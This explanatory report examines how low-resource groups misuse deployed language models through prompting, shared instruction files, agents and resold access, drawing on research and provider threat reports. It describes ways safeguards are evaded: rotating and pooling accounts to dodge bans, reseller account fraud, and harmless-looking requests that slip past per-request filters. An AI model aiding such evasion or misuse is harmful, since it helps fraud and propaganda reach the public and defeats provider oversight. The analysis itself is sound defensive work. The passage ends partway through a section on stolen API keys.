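# Prompt engineering by resource-scarce organisations as a channel for misuse of deployed language models

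## What counts as prompt engineering, and which organisations lack resources?

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and testing instructions for a language model until it does a particular job well. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Training a capable model is expensive, so a small number of companies do it and offer access to everyone else. A customer who could never afford to train a model can still shape its behaviour with a page of plain English. This makes prompt engineering useful to small businesses, schools and charities, but also to fraudsters, hackers and propagandists on small budgets.

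### Adapting a chatbot without training it

A housing charity with four staff might want a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about deposits, repairs and eviction notices. It would start from a deployed model, meaning a finished model that a company offers to users through an app or a programming interface (which lets the charity's own software send text to the model and get text back). The company, called the provider, sets the rules of use and can filter requests and close accounts.

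The prompt is all the text the model gets before it answers. The charity's prompt starts with a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that the tenant usually doesn't see. It tells the model to stick to housing, keep sentences short and send anyone facing eviction within a week to a human adviser. The charity then pastes in its leaflet on deposits, so that answers follow local law, and adds a few worked examples, each a typical question with the answer a good adviser would give. The tenant's question comes last. Staff test the prompt on fifty old enquiries, find the answers vague about deadlines, add a line about deadlines and test it again.

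The worked examples help because of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt with no change to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of translation, where a model can infer the pattern from a few pairs of sentences in two languages. Prompt engineering saves the cost of training, but the same paper lists three limits. A prompt has a maximum length, the model's ability limits what any prompt can achieve, and writing a good prompt requires understanding both the task and the model well.

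The main alternative to prompt engineering is fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's parameters for a particular job. The charity would need a set of answered enquiries to train on, someone who knows how to run the training, and either rented hardware or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. It could also use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Using an open-weight model doesn't require fine-tuning, though the two are easy to confuse. A group can download a model and only prompt it, without the developer or a provider monitoring its use.

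A group with a few thousand dollars cannot build a capable model, but it may manage to fine-tune a small one and can certainly write a prompt. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), training the smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, took 184,320 hours of processor time, or about $300,000 at consumer prices. The largest version cost more than $2.5 million. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that fine-tuning also takes computing power, data and expertise, but orders of magnitude less of each.

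Suppose the charity now wants its bot to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can build an agent, which is a model that completes a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent could look up the council's complaints page, fill in the form and save a copy. The software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the order of steps is called scaffolding. Staff can also write an instruction file, a set of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session, so that they don't have to explain the job each time.

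The provider runs safeguards, which are any measures to prevent, detect or limit misuse. A common one is a classifier, a separate detector that labels requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. A request for a bomb recipe is easy to classify, but dual-use requests, which either a legitimate or a malicious user could make, are hard. For example, the charity and a fraud crew might both ask for the same friendly message inviting a tenant to confirm an address before a deposit refund.

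### Who is short of what

A resource-scarce organisation is a group with a shared aim but too little money, computing power or expertise to build or retrain a capable model. It usually also lacks the staff to translate, write code or answer two hundred messages a day. An organisation may have some of these resources and lack others. For example, an extortion crew or a government ministry may have enough money but nobody who can train a model.

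Criminal crews want money from fraud, data theft and extortion. Hacktivists break into computer systems for a political cause. Extremist groups want recruits and attention, and by 2020 researchers had begun to test whether language models could write their material. Small influence firms sell political messaging through accounts and news sites that hide the paying client. Some state bodies are also short of resources, because a security service in a poor country may have wide powers but hardly any programmers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes recent cases involving most of these groups, including a hacktivist who attacked European political parties, a French advertising agency behind about 70 invented news sites, and a lone consultant who built phone-interception software for the Malian authorities.

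OpenAI made an early attempt to rank such groups by skill and resources in 2020, when it introduced GPT-3, a model notable for its in-context learning. The scale ran from people with low or moderate skill and resources, who might still manage to build a malicious product, to "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term agendas, often backed by a state. OpenAI's researchers studied the low end by monitoring forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They found a good deal of discussion after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployment. They also consulted professional threat analysts about the most advanced groups, and the analysts had noticed no change in those groups' operations.

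That verdict reflected the limits of language models at the time. Nobody had convincingly shown that a model beat existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what a model wrote were at a very early stage. Models were also unreliable, and a propaganda bot that produced nonsense one time in a hundred still needed a person to check everything it wrote. OpenAI's researchers expected models to eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors, and prompt engineering is a way of steering them.

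*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, reported that fine-tuning the largest models took so much computer memory that many organisations might be unable to do it. Most users also lacked the computing power to use full access to a model's parameters, even if they had it. The survey predicted that providers would keep the parameters to themselves and sell access to the output, which would leave in-context learning as the way to adapt a model. Its chapter on misuse concluded that most people who generate harmful content would lack the means to develop a model and would use one that a larger entity had deployed. The chapter also reported the cost of earlier propaganda campaigns. One Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article.

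Both accounts are now out of date. Open-weight models have weakened providers' control over parameters, although according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), relatively few actors still had the talent and computing power to run and modify the most capable ones. The 2020 scale is more outdated. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the sophistication of a cyber operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone operators and state teams now work in much the same way. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they show what a small group can achieve but are poor evidence of what the average one does.

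### Why a group differs from a lone user

An organisation needs only one member who is skilled at prompting, because it can divide the work and reuse the results. That member writes and tests the instructions, others with no prompting experience feed in names, topics or documents, and someone else checks the output. Once a prompt works, other members can copy it. The charity's system prompt works as well for a volunteer on her first day as for the colleague who spent a month on it.

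Malicious groups get the same benefit. In some of the influence operations Anthropic shut down, operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and the people producing content did not need to coordinate or even know one another.

The difference is one of degree, though, and models are shrinking it. The hacktivist who went after European parties worked alone, directing several agents, and kept up a campaign against 42 targets. When agents do work that would otherwise need more people, the volume of activity on an account is a poor guide to how many people are behind it.

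### Adapting a model, breaking its rules, and prompt injection

Public discussion often conflates three activities that involve writing prompts. Adapting a model means getting it to do a particular job well, as the charity does. Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model to do what its provider forbids. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that somebody else's application will process, so that the application follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. A landlord would have carried out a prompt injection if he hid a sentence in a tenancy agreement and the charity's bot obeyed it when a tenant uploaded the document. The charity and its tenant would be the victims.

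The technical literature separates jailbreaking from prompt injection well enough. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues, 2023) lists them as distinct vulnerabilities and separates both from threats, such as fraud and malware, and from preventive measures. Plain adaptation gets less attention because it exploits no flaw. It closely fits the definition of misuse in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, in which people deliberately use a model's intended abilities, such as generating language, to cause harm.

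The subject here is how resource-scarce organisations use models for their own ends, including by adapting or jailbreaking them. The same groups may also use prompt injection to attack other people's software, but that is an application security problem and calls for different defences.

Much of that needs no jailbreak. A crew that wants polite emails in good German, a summary of a long spreadsheet or a script that sorts addresses is asking for what thousands of offices ask for every day. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how much practical help models gave with criminal tasks beyond what a web search offers. Requests that looked harmless one by one drew more help than openly malicious ones or system-level jailbreaks. However, the help was minimal overall for complex crimes, and open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards gave substantially more.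 AISI also tested only text answers, not agents. The result is still a problem for any filter that judges one request at a time, because the malice lies in who is asking and what they do next, and neither appears in the request.

### How to judge a claim of misuse

Headlines often conflate the claim that a chatbot answered a dangerous question with the claim that a gang used a chatbot to rob people. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes whether a system X can do a harmful task Y at all (plausibility), how well it does Y (performance), and whether people actually use X for Y (observed use).

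Evidence that a misuse is plausible comes mostly from red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get the harmful result. One success proves that the misuse is possible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the testers may just not have found the right prompt. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and mention a study in which putting "Take a deep breath" in front of a request improved a model's performance. If such a small change can help, a patient group that shares its prompts may well get results that a company's testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin, so that a use counts as plausible if the model comes close enough that better tools or some fine-tuning could make up the difference.

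Performance evidence covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. Researchers get it from benchmark tests, experiments and cost models. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. This is good evidence that fake constituents could get replies, but it doesn't show whether any lobby group has used them.

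The most common omission from performance studies is a measure of uplift, which is how much more a group can do with a model than with the other means open to it. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result spread quickly among policymakers, but the exercise did not test whether an ordinary search engine would have done as well. Follow-up studies that did measure the difference produced less clear-cut results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs and AI supplies some of the missing ones. Uplift therefore differs from group to group. For a group without a fluent English speaker, the fair comparison is with the clumsy email it would otherwise have sent, and a test against professional copywriters would understate what the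 model adds.

Even careful experiments use volunteers in place of criminals, because it would be unethical to give a propaganda group a new model and observe how the group uses it. Applying laboratory results to real groups therefore always requires some extrapolation.

Evidence of observed use does not need to be extrapolated in this way. It comes from providers' monitoring of accounts, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. It can also correct bad guesses. In the 1980s, for example, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry advise asking of each case what the actor did with the model, who the actor was and how often it happened, because one person asking once is a different problem from dozens of groups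 asking every week.

Investigators see only the groups they catch. If the groups that escape notice are more skilled, adding cases can make the picture less accurate. No outside body verifies how much misuse the providers detect, and each provider sees only part of any operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform. A provider may see a group draft a thousand posts and never learn whether anyone read them. A confirmed case of use also does not establish uplift, because the group might have managed without the model.

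The framework covers the likelihood of misuse but not its severity, according to the summary from CSET, Goldstein's research centre at Georgetown University. It can only test for uses that someone has thought of. It also focuses mostly on people who use a model directly, but in most of the cyber operations Anthropic described in 2026, the AI was executing or orchestrating the work. A performance test of the model alone would miss much of those groups' capability, which lay partly in their scaffolding and instruction files.

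## How can a prompt replace training a model?

A language model's output depends on both its parameters and the text it receives, and for many tasks changing the text is enough.

### What a prompt changes

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. The probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to request x, written p_θ(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y.

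Fine-tuning produces a different model by changing its parameters θ. The trainer collects requests with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts θ in many small steps until those answers become more probable. A prompt c leaves θ unchanged and is added to the input the model conditions on, so the probability of an answer y to a request x becomes p_θ(y | c, x).

Suppose the housing charity wants to sort its messages by topic, and a tenant writes that the boiler has been off since Tuesday. Given only this message, the model will probably reply with advice about boilers and is very unlikely to answer with the single word "repairs". But if the charity puts three old messages before the new one, each followed by a one-word label ("repairs", "deposit", "eviction"), the most likely continuation by far is another one-word label. If the charity deletes the examples, the model goes back to giving advice,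 because its parameters never changed.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and explained this ability as a by-product of ordinary training. Training text contains many repeated patterns, such as a run of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a model must pick up the pattern partway through to predict such text well. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training.

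"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports how GPT-3 performed when its prompt contained an instruction alone, one example, or as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. Fine-tuning typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. Larger models gained more from examples in the prompt than smaller ones did, so the method improved as providers built bigger models.

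A prompt can set the task, format and tone and add examples and documents, as the charity's did, but it cannot supply an ability that the parameters don't support. A small model that writes broken German will keep doing so however good the instructions are. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes this limit as a "reachable set", all the behaviour that some prompt could get out of a fixed model. Prompting searches within that set, whereas fine-tuning changes it.

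### The test with extremist text

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, described what the change from training to prompting could mean for an extremist group. Their terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had tested GPT-2 the year before. To get extremist text from GPT-2, the centre had to fine-tune it on a large set of full-length manifestos. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match what a group without a state sponsor could afford. The resulting model was convincing, but it wrote in the style of a manifesto whatever the request, and a model trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another.

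Researchers changed GPT-3's output with prompts alone, without further training. When they asked it factual questions about a conspiracy movement, it gave neutral, mostly accurate answers. After they put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, its answers consistently favoured the movement. With other short prompts, GPT-3 imitated forum discussions and manifestos, and it wrote Russian posts from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. To avoid picking only the best results, the researchers reported output from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

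Three examples were enough because GPT-3 had already learned a great deal about extremist movements and how they talk in training, so the prompt only had to select a point of view. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because GPT-3 also had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. A prompt could replace the group's training run only because OpenAI had already done a much larger one.

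McGuffie and Newhouse also did not test the text on readers. They judged it against mechanisms that earlier research links to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity, and recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it. As specialists, they knew what to ask the model for. They got access through an OpenAI programme for academics and called OpenAI's preventive measures strong. They worried most about a copy of GPT-3 without safeguards, which at the time would have needed a large company's hardware to run.

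Both the models and the safeguards have changed since then. GPT-3 continued the text it received, so the user had to show it a pattern, whereas today's models are also trained to follow instructions and often need only a plain request. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once. The limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 1,050,000, enough for several books, according to eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. Providers now also train their models to refuse extremist requests and run classifiers on the text passing through them, so the 2020 result doesn't show what extremists can get from a commercial model today. However, the copy without safeguards that worried the researchers now exists in the form of open-weight models.

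### What a prompt is worth

One way to measure a prompt's value is to count the training examples it saves. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned one version of a small model to pick a category with no description of the task, and another to fill in a blank in a sentence that described the task. They repeated this with 10, 15, 20 and more examples, up to the full dataset, for a total of 1,892 training runs. The prompt's advantage is the average of n_plain(a) − n_prompt(a) over the range of accuracies that both versions reached, where n_plain(a) and n_prompt(a) are the numbers of examples that the versions without and with the prompt need to reach accuracy a.

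On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt reduced the number of training examples needed by about 3,500. The reduction was 752 on yes-or-no questions about a passage and 282 on a smaller test of inference. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted version needed 424 more examples than the version without a prompt. The researchers also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI the prompt kept nearly all its benefit, because with enough data the model learned what the names stood for. On a dataset with only 250 examples, most of the benefit disappeared. The prompted models were still fine-tuned, so the figures are at best a rough guide for a group that only prompts.

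Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured a prompt's value in computing power instead. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with the prompt as a model trained with C′ does without it, the prompt's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without any. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the gain was more than 175/6.7, or about 26. On two other tests, the gain was only about 2. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on some mathematics problems.

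Neither technique required any training, but worked examples multiplied the cost of an answer by between 5 and 50, and step-by-step prompting multiplied it by about 10. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models.

Later work suggests that standard prompting tricks lose value as models improve. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five techniques on older and newer versions of three model families. The newer GPT model gained little from structured prompts and sometimes did worse with them, probably because it already worked that way unprompted. The newer Qwen model still benefited a lot. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi,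 2025) tested elaborate prompts on 36 medical cases. The prompts helped models choose diagnostic tests, the task they had found hardest, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other tasks.

Instructions that contain real expertise have remained more useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 professional tasks with and without folders of expert-written instructions, some of which included scripts and reference material. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffolding, the folders raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Some smaller models with the folders matched larger ones without them. The gain was 28.8 percentage points on natural science tasks but only 9.7 on mathematics, which fits the idea that instructions help most where the model's training was limited. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

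*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such benefit for programming. It tested the instruction files that developers leave in their projects for coding agents. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and files written by a model slightly lowered it. The agents followed the instructions, so they ran more tests and explored more of the code, which raised costs by over 20%. Such files often describe how a project is laid out, which an agent can find out by looking. The two results are compatible if an instruction file helps only when it gives the model information it lacks and can't easily find.

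This matters for small groups because it makes expertise the main constraint. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own instruction folders before starting work, three set-ups did 8 to 12 points worse than with no folder. But models can improve prompts if they get feedback. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs a prompt on a few tasks, gives a language model the record of what went wrong, and keeps the model's rewritten prompt if it scores better. It also keeps several different prompts so that it doesn't get stuck improving a mediocre one. On six tasks, without changing any parameters, this beat reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The method needs a reliable way to score each attempt, which is easy for a maths problem and much harder for a propaganda campaign.

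### Prompting against fine-tuning

Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning often disagree because they give the two methods different models or different amounts of data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by using artificial languages that no model could have seen. They gave 18 open-weight models the same sample strings, either as training data or in the prompt, and checked whether each model rated new grammatical strings as more probable than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on the language the samples came from, and the two methods tied on related languages. Prompting results varied much more between models. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested other kinds of generalisation, also with matched data, and found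 that prompting was often more flexible than fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning beats prompting more clearly on narrow practical tasks. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), which tested models on marking student essays, fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters raised its score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.222 to 0.353. The model was prompted without worked examples before fine-tuning, so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap. The best fine-tuned version only matched GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model working from a prompt. A group that can't fine-tune can therefore often make up the difference by renting a better model. In *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of code for designing computer chips, some general models came close to specialised ones when given strong prompts, but did not reliably match them when the specialised training suited the task.

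Political persuasion allows a closer comparison on a task that propagandists care about. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the model's instructions at random. A basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.34 points, while an instruction to argue with plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.60, or 27% more. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

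The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned two open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They had more success with a separate "reward model", trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for open-weight models but only 0.63 for leading commercial ones. It made a Llama model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on cheap hardware, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

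At its most effective, training raised persuasiveness by 51%, compared with 27% for prompting. But on average, the best prompt raised persuasiveness by about as many points as the reward model did for open-weight models, and the prompt was only a few sentences long. Training the reward model required tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured, which few small groups could collect. The prompt, which instructed models to use facts, also made them less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, which would matter less to a dishonest campaign than to an honest one.

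The 27% gain did not carry over to newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same approach on seven models with 19,145 participants and found no overall benefit. GPT-5 shifted the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11 with the instruction to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did slightly better with the information prompt. A propaganda group would therefore need to test its prompt again on each new model to know whether it helps, and reliable tests of persuasion take thousands of participants. Still, the models needed little help to persuade people. In the first of the two experiments, their average effect was larger than that of real campaign advertisements, and across both experiments a model refused to persuade in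 only one conversation.

Participants in both studies were paid. It is much less certain that people would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

A prompt costs nothing upfront, but the user pays for its tokens each time their software sends the model a request (a call). Fine-tuning costs money at the start but can make a long prompt unnecessary. If fine-tuning costs F dollars, the prompt has L tokens and the provider charges r dollars per token, the two cost the same after F/(L × r) calls.

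Suppose an instruction is 2,000 tokens long, the price is $1 per million tokens, and a fine-tuning job costs $200. The instruction costs $0.002 per call, so fine-tuning breaks even after 100,000 calls. A group that sends 500 messages a day would take 200 days to make that many calls.

Actual prices vary widely and have mostly been falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price of $4. All three models offer caching, in which the provider keeps the processed form of a repeated instruction and charges less to reuse it. The table applies these prices to the same 2,000-token instruction and the same assumed $200 job.

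| Model | Instruction cost per call | Calls to break even | Cost per call with caching | Calls to break even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.016 | 12,500 | $0.0004 | 500,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.008 | 25,000 | $0.0008 | 250,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0004 | 500,000 | $0.00004 | 5,000,000 |

Caching moves the break-even point 10 to 40 times further away, but only for a group that calls the model often. These figures exclude the initial charge for storing the instruction. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, the price guide ThePricer lists $10 per million tokens for normal input, $12.50 to store text for five minutes and $1 to reuse it. A single call therefore costs more with caching, but two calls within five minutes cost $13.50 per million tokens instead of $20.

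The calculation assumes that both methods do the job equally well and that the fine-tuned model costs the same to run. A small fine-tuned model may be cheaper per answer, which would favour fine-tuning. But $200 doesn't cover the staff time needed to collect good examples, or the cost of fine-tuning again when a better model comes out. Prompting will usually be cheaper for a small group with changing tasks. Fine-tuning makes more sense for one narrow task that the group repeats hundreds of thousands of times.

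### Where prompting falls short

A group can supply knowledge the model lacks by pasting in a document, but it has to have the document and know that it matters. The expert folders in Li and colleagues' tests came from people who already knew the work. A group without such a person can ask the model to write the instructions, but it may not notice when they are wrong.

On long tasks, an agent may drift, meaning that it gradually stops following its instructions. Everything the agent reads and writes is added to the text that shapes its next step, so after a few hours the group's instructions may be one page among hundreds. Early mistakes also stay in the text, and later steps can build on them. Fine-tuning should be less prone to drift because its effect lies in the parameters, which are the same at every step. It is harder to say how much drift affects results in practice. In *SkillsBench*,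 81 of the 87 tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour, and even the best set-up failed about a third of the time with expert instructions. Agents usually found and opened those instructions, so many of the failures came later, but the tests did not separate drift from lack of ability.

A group that relies on prompting also depends on a model that someone else controls. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the further training OpenAI had given them. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger difference than their best prompt made. OpenAI could also have made the model less persuasive, and its customers would have had no say. Providers can also withhold a model from most customers, as OpenAI does by requiring approval to use some versions for cybersecurity work. And since a hosted model receives the whole prompt on every call,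 the group has to send its instructions to a company that has reason to close its account.

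## How do small groups share prompts and get access to models?

A group that adapts a model by prompting needs instructions, which are easy to store and copy, and access to the model, which the provider can end at any time. Groups that have lost their accounts, or don't want one in their own name, can now get access through a criminal market.

### From one member's prompt to a shared tool

After testing her prompt, an employee at the housing charity can save it as an instruction file. Volunteers can then use the file without reading it or knowing why each line is there. If tenants complain that the advice on repairs is too long, somebody changes a line, and every later session uses the new version.

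Malicious groups do much the same. In the influence operations Anthropic described in September 2026, operators increasingly worked from saved files instead of writing individual prompts. They reused doctrine files across hundreds of sessions, kept lists of banned words inside their agents, and shared files of approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. Some ran software that called Claude in fixed batches, and one operator was preparing a course to teach others the workflow.

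Most of these files have an equivalent in any campaign office. A list of banned words is a style guide, and a list of approved sources replaces part of an editor's work. A new writer may take weeks to learn such rules and may object to some of them, but a model is given all of them at the start of every session, though it may stop following some of them if the session is long.

One operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, ran on a shared agent platform. Each workspace had its own memory files, to which members gradually added banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One member loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The members shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, yet every workspace contained the same playbook. Although the files saved the group a lot of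 writing, people still supervised the output. Correctors passed drafts to managers, and a committee gave approval.

Operators can also reuse a template for a different job. A Kenyan operator had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 political posts, and used the same template word for word to promote retail brands. According to Anthropic, the operator had already decided the political message and used the model for volume and a natural tone. In China, a local state security bureau wrote up its daily reporting workflow as a manual for the rest of its staff, with a ready-made prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. A manual like this would help any organisation in which few people know how to prompt, though the bureau itself is not short of power or money.

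Revising the instructions still takes skill. In a Russian espionage operation that was far better resourced than most of the groups discussed here, the human operators stepped in mainly to edit the instruction files when a workflow needed refining. A small group that loses its best prompt writer can keep using the old files, but it may struggle to fix them when a new model responds differently. It can't rely on the model to fix them either, because some of the agents that Li and colleagues tested did worse with instructions they had written themselves.

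Anthropic could see the files and how often operators reused them, but it had no comparison group working without them. Reuse is good evidence that operators found the files convenient, but weaker evidence that the files improved the results. Gloaguen and colleagues found that programmers also write instruction files that barely help. For a propaganda group, the main benefit may be that people who never meet can produce consistent work.

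Thieves evidently think tested prompts are worth stealing. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a break-in at a company that generates media with AI. The attackers took its prompts, agent instructions and source code, then used the material for extortion.

### What agents, memory and public scaffolding add

One person with an agent can supervise work that used to occupy several people, whereas a chatbot still needs someone at the keyboard, even with a good prompt. Anthropic's report describes a Bangladeshi operator of a fake-news campaign who wrote a program to request 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude. A second script scheduled the finished videos up to a month ahead, and the operation then ran with little supervision.

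Saved memory lets a group stop work and resume it later. Without it, each session starts from the instruction file alone, and someone has to explain the earlier work. One hacking group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, saved its target lists, the state of each operation and its standing instructions between sessions, so its agents could resume a campaign midway with all the earlier context. Memory also lets a colleague take over without a long briefing, which helps a group whose members work odd hours or drop out.

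Many small groups could not write the scaffolding for such agents themselves, but they can often download it. In November 2025, Anthropic documented how a suspected state group used agents to carry out attacks with little human direction. Publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

An attack that Google investigated shows how few parts a group may need. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker who was probably after money assembled a system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The agents followed playbooks in plain text files and collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours. That time excludes writing the playbooks, so it is a better measure of how fast a prepared group can move than of how fast a beginner can learn.

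### Ordinary accounts and resellers

The simplest way to get access to a model is to sign up for an account. The consultant who built Mali's phone-interception software had one Claude subscription, and the Kenyan operator also used one account. But the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts to get around limits and avoid detection, and Anthropic traced a set of Iranian surveillance tools to free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. An ordinary account is cheap and reliable, and it comes with the model the customer paid for. However, the provider can study a malicious group's activity and close its account, and groups in countries that the provider doesn't serve can't sign up openly.

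Resellers offer a way round both problems. A reseller collects accounts or credits, passes its customers' requests to the provider and sends back the answers. Many customers may only want a lower price or a model that is unavailable where they live. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices. Resellers can offer these discounts because they steal accounts or open fake ones to collect free trials and promotional credits.

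Kirk works for Okta, a company that sells login security and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but some of its evidence is first-hand. One reseller relied on the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. A mistake in the reseller's set-up revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. At a company offering free trials of AI video, Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to create accounts in a month, from 251 IP addresses.

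In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, reported a similar pattern among more serious attackers. They used software that automatically registers accounts, pools them and spreads requests among them, both to keep their access after bans and to use free trials instead of paying. The groups it named were espionage groups linked to China, but some of the software was public, so smaller groups could use it too.

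Pooling also means that an account no longer corresponds to a single organisation. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A provider sees only unrelated projects in such an account, and banning the account cuts off all the customers without identifying any of them.

People who buy access from resellers risk being defrauded. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which Anthropic calls GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program on their computers that stole any real Claude logins they had, and the group sold these logins to other resellers.

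Such a switch is a particular concern for a group that relies on careful prompting, because a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. If a reseller changes the model without notice, the group's results may get worse, and it may waste days rewriting a prompt that wasn't the problem. The group also has to trust the reseller with its instruction files. According to Anthropic, the operators of these relays often save conversations without their customers' consent, and some sell them to companies that want training data.

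### What a stolen key is worth

Software that uses a model sends an API key, a long string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. A session token similarly identifies a browser that has already logged in. Anyone who copies a key or token can usually use the account without its password.

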